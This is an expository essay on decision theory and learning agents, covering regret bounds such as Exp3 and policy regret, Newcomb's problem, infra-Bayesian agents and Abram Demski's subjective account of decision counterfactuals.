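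Demski has in mind a guarantee that if the world fits one of the agent's partial hypotheses, the agent will eventually do at least as well as that hypothesis implies it can. This answers the critic because it concerns rewards that the agent receives, so someone could test it by counting them. The agent also needs only a partly informative hypothesis that fits the world, rather than a full description of it. But the designer still has to give the agent useful hypotheses, because the guarantee is worthless if the only one that fits the world implies just that the agent can get at least zero reward.

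In 2021 Demski considered it a wide-open question when such agents learn. A commenter replied that the absence of traps was clearly enough, at least in simple cases. If time divides into episodes and nothing carries over from one to the next, an agent can treat each of a finite number of hypotheses as an option, try them out, and learn which to follow. The commenter suggested using an existing method, Exp3, for this.

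### What a regret bound guarantees

Exp3 comes from the study of *bandit problems*, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines and sees only what the chosen machine pays. Theorists usually judge a method by its regret, the difference between what it earned and what a comparison strategy would have earned. The comparison strategy is normally to always choose the one machine that would have earned the most overall.

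Exp3 chooses at random but favours options that have given high payoffs. It receives only the chosen option's payoff, and corrects for this by dividing that payoff by the probability of choosing that option. If it had a one in four chance of choosing an option and receives 0.5 from it, it credits that option with 2 and the others with 0. On average, an option's credit equals the payoff it would have given if chosen.

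Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, give the following limit on its expected regret over J rounds with k options, when payoffs run from 0 to 1:

√(7 · J · k · ln k)

With two options and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 312, or 0.03 a round. Over a million rounds it is about 3,115, or 0.003 a round. The bound holds without a prior about which option is better, and even if the payoffs follow no stable pattern.

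For a single choice, the formula limits the loss to 3.1, but nobody can lose more than 1, so the bound isn't useful until about the tenth round. Even over 10,000 rounds, it limits only the total loss, so the agent could choose as badly as possible in 300 of them, and nobody can predict which ones. The bound doesn't assure someone who faces Newcomb's problem once, or who has to decide whether to accept a job, that they will choose well.

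### The counterfactual inside regret

Regret compares what an agent earned with what it *would have earned* by doing something else. A bound on regret can therefore support an account of counterfactuals only if people already agree on what the agent would have earned, and they disagree about this in Newcomb's problem.

Suppose an agent faces the boxes repeatedly, and the predictor assumes the agent will repeat its last choice. The big box is full if the agent took one box in the previous round and empty if it took two. The table shows what each strategy earns per round once the agent has settled into it, and two ways of calculating what the other strategy would have earned.

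| Strategy | Earns | Other strategy, with the same boxes | Other strategy, with the predictor responding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one box | $10 | $11 | $1 |
| Always two boxes | $1 | $0 | $10 |

Regret is normally calculated with the contents of the boxes held fixed. The one-boxer then has a regret of $1 a round and the two-boxer has none, so a method with a good regret bound has to learn to take two boxes. Exp3's regret grows by $1 each time it takes one box. Its regret bound, scaled for payoffs from $0 to $11, is about $34,000 over a million rounds. On average, it can therefore take one box in at most 3.4 per cent of the rounds, and it earns at most about $1.31 a round. It would have earned $10 a round by always taking one box.

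Arora and colleagues think the usual definition of regret loses much of its meaning when the environment reacts to the agent. It compares the agent with someone who plays a different strategy while the opponent still responds to the original one. An agent can then reduce its regret by making the alternatives worse, without earning any more itself. They say such an agent is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". The two-boxer does this by keeping the big box empty. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise concludes that the usual definition has no natural interpretation against an opponent that adapts.

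They propose *policy regret* instead, which compares what the agent earned with what it would have earned if it had followed the other strategy from the start and the opponent had responded to that strategy. By this measure, always taking one box beats always taking two by $9 a round.

No method can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent that penalises one particular first move forever. An agent with an even chance of making that move has an expected policy regret of about 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. Its ordinary regret is zero, because nothing it does after the first round changes its losses. A bound on ordinary regret can therefore hold even when an agent's first move has permanently made it worse off.

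They do get a guarantee if the opponent remembers only a fixed number of recent rounds. The agent divides its time into blocks, makes one choice for each block, and learns from the block's average payoff. By the end of a block, the opponent is responding only to the current choice. In the repeated Newcomb problem, the predictor remembers only one round. With blocks of 16 rounds, the bound on policy regret over 10,000 rounds is about 1,890, or 0.19 a round. In dollars, this means the agent averages at least about $7.90 a round, so it has to take one box most of the time.

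A causal decision theorist can welcome this result. Since the predictor only looks at the previous round, taking one box now causes the next box to be full, which is a good causal reason to do it. The old dispute returns if the predictor foresees the agent's current choice. One theorist will say that each round pays $10 for one box and $1 for two, so the one-boxer has no regret. Another will say that the contents were already fixed, so the one-boxer gave up a dollar. Both kinds of regret depend on a function that gives the payoff for every action, including the ones the agent doesn't take, and the two theorists disagree about that function.

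### Choosing a measure of performance

Caspar Oesterheld argues that this difficulty affects any attempt to rank decision theories by how well they do. There is no agreed way to say which theory does better, even in a single decision problem. He suspects that choosing a measure of performance is about as hard as choosing a decision theory, because it is fairly easy to get from a plausible measure to the theory it favours and back.

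In Newcomb's problem, which decision theory comes out ahead depends on how we compare winnings. If we compare the average winnings of people who take one box with those of people who take two, we are using conditional expectation, and evidential decision theory comes out ahead. If we compare each person's winnings with what they would have won from the same boxes by choosing differently, causal decision theory does. If we compare them with what the person would have won had their decision function returned something else, functional decision theory does.

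Some people find this needlessly subtle and propose putting a thousand people through a problem and counting the money. That would show how much each group won, but not whether the groups had the same opportunities, and causal decision theorists deny that they did. A tournament with many different problems doesn't help much either, because the winner depends on which problems the organisers include and how often each comes up.

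The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar complaint about functional decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares often say that functional agents get more utility than others, but they limit this claim to problems where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves or would behave. Schwarz asks what kind of dependence they mean. If evidential dependence counts, evidential agents will often do better. Causal decision theorists will say that Newcomb's problem doesn't qualify. Schwarz thinks functional agents might get more utility on some special reading of the condition, but that nobody has an independent reason to adopt that reading.

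Some guarantees remain useful despite Oesterheld's argument. Where no predictor or common cause links the agent's choice to its circumstances, the measures agree, and a bound on regret means the same thing to everyone. An agent choosing between slot machines can rely on Exp3 whatever its owner thinks about Newcomb's problem. Demski's theorem covers only cases like this, because it assumes there are no Newcomb-like problems. In other cases, a theorem can show that an agent does well by one measure, but people who prefer another measure can accept the proof and still deny that the agent decides well.

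### Counting only what the agent receives

Oesterheld and colleagues' theory of bounded inductive rationality avoids disputes about payoffs nobody received by leaving them out. They explicitly reject the demand for low regret, and they show why with a choice between a safe option that pays ½ and a risky option that contains 1 if the agent's program turns it down and nothing otherwise. An agent that always plays safe earns ½ a round and misses 1, while an agent that always takes the risk earns nothing and misses ½. Both have a regret of ½ a round, so regret doesn't favour the agent that earns more. The agent could reduce its regret by choosing at random, if the environment couldn't foresee the result. But Oesterheld and colleagues find it implausible that rationality should require this, and they note that minimising regret can even mean minimising what one earns.

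Their own guarantee is that if the agent can easily identify an option that always pays at least a certain amount when taken, the agent will average at least that amount in the long run. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, taking one box always pays $10, so the agent must end up averaging $10. It can do that only by taking one box nearly always.

This result is stronger than anything Demski has for his own theory, and it covers a case that his permissive version would exclude. But it has no deadline, so an agent could choose badly for any finite number of rounds and still satisfy it. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this and argue that people could not, in practice, use any theory to work out what odds to accept on a particular unproved conjecture. Their agents also consider only the reward for the current choice, not how it might affect later ones. Such an agent would press a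 button that gave a high reward today and ruined every later round.

The guarantee can be weak when two such agents meet. Suppose they repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. They may learn to cooperate, which methods that minimise regret can't do. But the theory guarantees each only 1 on average, because that is the most either can be sure of whatever the other does. Almost any pattern of play that gives both more than 1 is also possible, and the theory doesn't determine which they will reach.

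### Learners that face predictors

More familiar learning methods can do worse. Many programs that learn from rewards estimate the reward from each action and usually take the action with the highest estimate. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 study of such learners by James Bell and his co-authors, in environments that respond to the agent's policy as well as to its actions. Bell and his co-authors proved that these learners can settle only on a policy that is *ratifiable*, meaning that its actions still look best once the agent has adopted it. In some environments, they can therefore never settle on the policy that brings the most reward.

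It can happen in a slightly altered version of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent chooses at random, and the predictor knows the probabilities but not which choice will result. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the predictor puts $10 in the big box with probability p, independently of the agent's actual choice. The agent will record an average of 10p dollars for taking one box and 1 + 10p for taking two. Since two boxes always average a dollar more, the agent takes them more and more often, p falls towards zero, and the agent ends up earning about $1 a round. It could have earned $10 a round by always taking one box. But that policy isn't ratifiable, because an agent following it would get $11 whenever it experimented with taking two.

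The agent's records are accurate here and it already uses conditional expectations, so neither better feedback nor a switch from counterfactuals would help. It goes wrong by comparing single actions while its policy stays the same. To find out that one-boxing earns more, it would have to compare whole policies, for instance by following each one long enough for the predictor to respond. The earlier agent that learned in blocks did well for a similar reason.

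Aryal and colleagues built a learning agent that does compare policies, which they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent of this kind. The agent can keep a set of possible worlds, instead of a single probability for everything it is unsure about, and choose the policy with the best worst case. In an environment where it had no basis for assigning probabilities, its worst-case regret was lower than that of ordinary Bayesian learners. In Newcomb's problem, it chose the policy that earned the most, while the standard methods they tested did not.

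Their tests used problems with only a few possible outcomes, and nothing carried over from one round to the next, so there could be no traps. The agent also had a model of the type of environment it was in, so its success in Newcomb's problem doesn't show that an agent could discover by itself that a predictor was responding to its policy. When they call one-boxing optimal, they count how the predictor responds, which a two-boxer would say is the wrong way to judge a choice between boxes whose contents are already fixed.

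Vanessa Kosoy, one of the researchers who developed infra-Bayesianism, thinks that decision theorists create much of this trouble for themselves. They usually take a model of the world as given, such as a causal graph, and then ask how an agent should use it to choose. She argues that this question can't be separated from how the agent learns the model, because a type of model has meaning only together with a method for learning models of that type. This is a good reason to distrust any account of counterfactuals that doesn't explain how an agent could learn them. But it doesn't settle what a learner should try to achieve. Exp3 and the agent that learns in blocks can face the same predictor and see the same kind of payoffs, yet Exp3 learns to take two boxes and the other agent learns to take one, because their designers chose different definitions of regret.

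## Has the original question been answered, replaced or dropped?

Someone who measures regret with the boxes held fixed is asking a different question from someone who lets the predictor respond, so neither can refute the other. Part of the dispute about subjective counterfactuals is also between people asking different questions. Critics say that Demski and others have abandoned the original problem, but people have wanted at least three things from a theory of decision counterfactuals. Some want a definition of the correct counterfactual for every problem we can describe, some want an agent that reliably chooses well, and some just want to stop being confused about how anyone can choose when only one choice is going to happen.

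### Defining the correct counterfactual

Soares and Fallenstein's ideal process would take any problem description and identify the best decision. The subjective theory seems to drop this requirement, because it allows two agents given the same description to have different counterfactuals.

A defender can say that the demand never had an answer. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* lists eight things people might mean by calling one decision theory better than another. If we ask what would happen if a miracle overrode the agent's programming at the moment of choice, two-boxing does better, since the prediction no longer has to match the choice. If we ask which actual agents end up richer, one-boxing does better. The post concludes that once we specify exactly which question we mean, there is nothing left to debate. One reader replied that people before modern chemistry might also have thought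 there was no best way to classify materials. That is a fair warning against giving up early, but another reader pointed out that the comparison works only if decision theory is meant to help people make something, such as useful agents. Most arguments about Newcomb's problem don't treat it that way.

Demski's position is stricter than the word "subjective" suggests. The summary of *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* concludes from his Dutch book that evidential decision theory "gives the correct counterfactuals". An agent still has its own probabilities, but given those, the Dutch book leaves only one acceptable counterfactual expectation for each option it might take. This answers the original question, though causal decision theorists reject the answer. It doesn't cover options that the agent is certain it won't take, which are the ones that led people to look for logical counterfactuals.

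The answer also makes it harder to say what a counterfactual is. Demski's axiom treats "if I did B, A would happen" as a claim that can be true or false. He had hoped that the probability of this claim could equal the conditional probability of A given B, but he knew of an argument against the corresponding idea for ordinary conditionals, which the philosopher Robert Stalnaker had proposed. Suppose an agent is equally likely to take one box or two, and the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time. Given that the agent takes one box, the big box is full with probability 0.9. Let the claim "if I took one box, the big box would be full" have probability 0.9 too, and let the two figures stay equal whatever the agent learns. If it learned that the box was full, both would become 1. If it learned that the box was empty, both would become 0. The agent now considers full and empty equally likely,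 so the claim must have a probability of 0.5, which contradicts the 0.9. (A causal decision theorist would have said 0.5 from the start.)

Demski called his hope "possibly deranged". A reader had suggested treating a counterfactual as a strength of expectation rather than a claim that is true or false, and Demski said he had been leaning that way. This avoids the contradiction, but then there may be no fact that makes an agent's counterfactual correct, and we can ask which one is correct only relative to the agent's other beliefs.

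Some people are still looking for a definition. *Operationalizing FDT* tries to define a logical version of Pearl's operation of setting a variable. Its example is Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a traveller stranded in the desert only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him once they reach town.

### Building an agent that chooses well

In a footnote, Soares and Fallenstein say they want a procedure that reliably identifies the best available action, and that it matters less whether people call it decision theory. They also want an ideal that artificial systems could approximate. If this was the real aim, counterfactuals were only a means to it, and an agent that chose well without the correct ones would be good enough. A defender of the subjective theory can therefore say that the theory replaces a question about definitions with the question that mattered. That question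 remains unanswered, because nobody has proved that agents with subjective counterfactuals learn to choose well.

Demski's later essay *Coherent Care* explicitly makes a similar change of question. One way to do decision theory is to give advice, starting from what an agent believes and wants at one moment. Another is to design a decision procedure, put it into a problem and see how it performs. Demski prefers to define a decision problem in the second way, as a function that takes a decision procedure and returns a world and an amount of utility. The function can depend on what the procedure would do in various situations, but not on the procedure's code.

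This lets a designer compare procedures without logical counterfactuals. The designer can put a one-boxer and a two-boxer into the same function and calculate what each earns, much as Alexei can calculate what each sequence of button presses does in his video game. But this works only from outside the problem. Emmy, who lives inside her environment, has no such function, and her difficulty was the reason for wanting a theory. The ban on reading code also seems to exclude the version of Troll Bridge in which the troll reacts to *why* the agent crossed.

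### Choosing when only one choice will happen

In the discussion of his 2021 post, Demski distinguishes the counterfactuals of ordinary speech from those that agents use to choose. He thinks he understands the ordinary ones fairly well. On his account, "If it had rained, we would not have come" gives a conditional probability from an earlier point of view, before the speaker knew that they had come. When no earlier point of view works, the speaker may use that of an imagined reasonable person who doesn't know the details.

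Decision counterfactuals serve a different purpose. Demski says that an agent chooses by comparing estimates of how good its options are, and he calls these estimates counterfactual if they are still well defined for an action the agent knows it won't take. This removes some of the mystery, because a deterministic machine can store the number 10 next to an option it will reject without anyone having to describe a world where its program returns something else. But a stored zero would fit the definition equally well. In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant wanted to explain how real agents get numbers that lead them to choose the larger amount of money, and the subjective theory leaves this to learning.

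Kosoy suggests a different source of the confusion. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), she compares an agent that predicts itself to the paradoxes of self-reference in mathematics. If someone tells you what you will do, you may do the opposite. An agent also has to work with all its hypotheses, so each must be computationally simpler than the agent, and none can contain the agent. She treats this as another case where the truth is not among the agent's hypotheses, which infra-Bayesianism should be able to handle. If she is right, a realistic learner never has the complete description of itself that causes the trouble. But the five-and-ten agent does have one, because it can read its own program, which is short.

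Some philosophers try to remove the confusion without making counterfactuals subjective. Arif Ahmed has described cases where determinism seems to favour evidential decision theory. In one, you must choose between two bets on whether the past state of the world was such as to cause you to take the second bet. If it was, the first bet pays $10 and the second pays $1. If it wasn't, you lose $1 on the first bet and $10 on the second. You can't affect the past, and the first bet is $9 better whatever the past was like, so causal decision theory recommends it. But everyone who takes the first bet loses $1, and everyone who takes the second wins $1.

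Boris Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, thinks Newcomb's problem supports causal decision theory and Ahmed's cases support evidential decision theory. He proposes that you evaluate an option by considering possible worlds where you take it and everything your decision doesn't causally affect is as it actually is. His rule also has you assume that such worlds exist. If the unaffected facts determine what you do, then assuming that you could take the second bet means assuming that the past causes you to take it, so the second bet wins $1. In such cases, Kment's rule agrees with evidential decision theory.

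This answers someone who believes their choice is determined but doesn't know what it will be. It seems less helpful to an agent that has proved it will not take the $10, because that agent knows there is no possible world of the kind Kment tells it to assume.

### Would a good learner explain anything?

Demski and Kosoy disagreed about whether it is enough for an agent to choose well. Demski said that to solve Troll Bridge in a meaningful way, an agent must "respect logic", and that infra-Bayesian agents don't. Kosoy asked for an example where an infra-Bayesian agent would do badly as a result.

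Demski had no such example and didn't want to argue that these agents were defective. He used "respecting logic" to mean giving probability 1 to whatever one can prove, or 0 to whatever one can refute, within some limit on the length of proofs. He complained that it is hard even to state an interesting version of Troll Bridge for an agent that doesn't do this. The obvious version, in which the troll punishes exploration, seems unfair. He thought agents that learn from rewards might handle Troll Bridge well. But a highly capable one presumably does something like logical reasoning internally, though its learning algorithm contains no logic, and the algorithm wouldn't explain how that reasoning avoids the Troll Bridge proof.

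Their discussion of the "procrastination paradox" shows the same difference. An agent wants a button pressed at some point and doesn't care when, so it can always leave the job until tomorrow. Demski said that logical induction offers a framework for thinking about what behaviour is reasonable here more than a positive result. But he also thought that an agent using it would eventually press the button in practice, and he sketched an argument for this. To keep waiting, the agent would have to become almost certain that it would press the button later, and he didn't think it could, because some probability would always remain that the button never gets pressed. Kosoy said she would be interested to see a rigorous theorem.

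Kosoy thinks standards for beliefs should come from standards for action, so a learning algorithm with a strong enough guarantee would leave little for her to explain. She doesn't have that algorithm yet. She hopes for practical algorithms with good regret bounds over a rich set of hypotheses, but said that even ordinary Bayesian learning had such algorithms only for poor sets, such as environments with few states.

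Demski claimed only that his kind of insight mattered to anyone interested in counterfactual reasoning, not that it was likely to be necessary for making AI systems safe. He could have claimed a little more, because a guarantee holds only under the conditions of its theorem, and someone who knows which step of the Troll Bridge reasoning is wrong can better judge a new problem outside those conditions. But his own theory doesn't clearly identify that step either, since it permits agents to cross without showing that refusing is a mistake.

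### What subjective probability achieved

Demski's main precedent for giving up on uniquely correct counterfactuals is probability theory. John Maynard Keynes held that logic determines how strongly evidence supports a conclusion. In 1926, Frank Ramsey replied that no such logical relations seemed to exist, and he treated probability as a person's degree of belief, which could be measured by the bets they would accept. Bruno de Finetti independently reached a similar view. Both stopped requiring people with the same evidence to have the same probabilities, but their approach still led to several theorems.

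The coherence theorems show that a bookmaker can make a certain profit from someone, called a Dutch book, if that person's betting odds break the rules of probability, but not if the odds obey them. Demski's argument that counterfactual expectations must match conditional ones is a counterpart to the first result. He can't yet have a counterpart to the second, because nobody has finished listing the constraints that would be enough to rule out Dutch books.

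One of de Finetti's results counts against Demski. De Finetti proved that if a bookmaker refunds a bet when a condition fails, the bet's price must follow the usual formula for conditional probability, or a bookmaker can profit. Demski's plan to treat refunded bets as basic means rejecting that formula.

De Finetti's representation theorem concerns someone who thinks the order of a series of results doesn't matter, so that for any number of coin tosses, every sequence with the same number of heads is equally likely. The theorem shows that, if the series could go on forever, this person must give any particular sequence of n tosses with k heads the probability

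∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ),

where θ is a possible chance of heads and μ says how much weight the person gives to each possible chance. They therefore reason exactly as if the coin had a fixed but unknown bias, even if they don't believe in objective chances. This lets a subjectivist explain why people talk about the coin's bias at all.

A counterpart of de Finetti's theorem for counterfactuals would explain why people talk as if there were a fact about what the other option would have paid. Nobody seems to have proved one, and de Finetti's own theorem doesn't provide that explanation.

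Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly and thinks the order of the rounds doesn't matter. The theorem implies that the agent reasons as if each option had an unknown but stable pattern of payoffs *when the agent takes it*, which is a conditional expectation. It implies nothing about what taking two boxes would have paid in a round where the agent took one. An agent that learns will also choose differently in later rounds, so it can't really think the order doesn't matter. Richens and Everitt's theorem about causal models is closer to what Demski needs, but it assumes that a true causal graph exists.

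David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem on the merging of opinions in 1962. If two people with different priors agree about which events have probability zero, and then see the same evidence, each should be certain that their forecasts will converge. The theorem has no counterpart for counterfactuals. The optimist and the pessimist at the bridge don't see the same evidence, and even two people who do will never see what would have happened if they had taken another option. Demski hopes to prove that an agent's counterfactual expectations approach its own conditional expectations, but that wouldn't show that two agents come to agree with each other.

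None of these theorems settled which prior to start with, and people still argue about that. But they made the problem less troubling by showing that shared evidence often makes the choice of prior matter less. A defender can fairly reply that Blackwell and Dubins published their theorem 36 years after Ramsey wrote his essay, and that the subjective theory of counterfactuals is much younger than that. So the precedent is a good reason to try Demski's approach, but it doesn't show that the approach will work, because counterfactuals still lack most of the results that made subjective probability so successful.

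### What would be left if Demski succeeded

Demski never said that his theory would complete decision theory. At the end of his 2021 post, he lists two areas that would remain even if the mathematics worked out:

- *Logical updatelessness* is the problem of how an agent can follow the plan it would have chosen before it learned certain facts, including mathematical ones.
- *Multiagent rationality* is the problem of how agents that reason about one another should choose, as in the prisoner's dilemma or the game of Chicken, where each driver wants the other to swerve.

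The usual example for updatelessness is "counterfactual mugging". A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000 only if you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a plan to pay is worth $4,950 on average, but once you have seen tails, paying just loses you $100. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) adds that the predictor comes back a week later and asks again, based on the same toss. By your original probabilities the calculation hasn't changed, so it seems you should pay again.

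If the predictor uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, the agent needs a prior that doesn't include the digit's value. *Coherent Care* calls this "a real cost", because it is unclear which mathematical truths the prior should include. The problem of the prior therefore arises again. Demski also thought that logical updatelessness might create serious problems for reasoning among several agents, though it still seemed to him the best hope for cases like these.

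Soares and Fallenstein used a blackmail case against evidential decision theory, and Demski lists that case under logical updatelessness. Even complete success with subjective counterfactuals would therefore leave part of Soares and Fallenstein's original question open.

### Where the authors stand now

In *Abram Demski*, his profile for the research training programme MATS, Demski says that he has since "de-prioritized" perfecting decision theory, including the choice between causal and evidential theories. He now studies when one learner should trust another, using one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and a second to represent progress in AI. He doesn't say there that he has changed his mind about counterfactuals.

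Taylor now says that policy-dependent source code, one of her proposals, works less well than she thought when she wrote about it. Readers commenting on Demski's 2021 post have asked whether anyone seriously attempted the mathematics and whether he still finds the approach promising, but the thread shows no reply from him.
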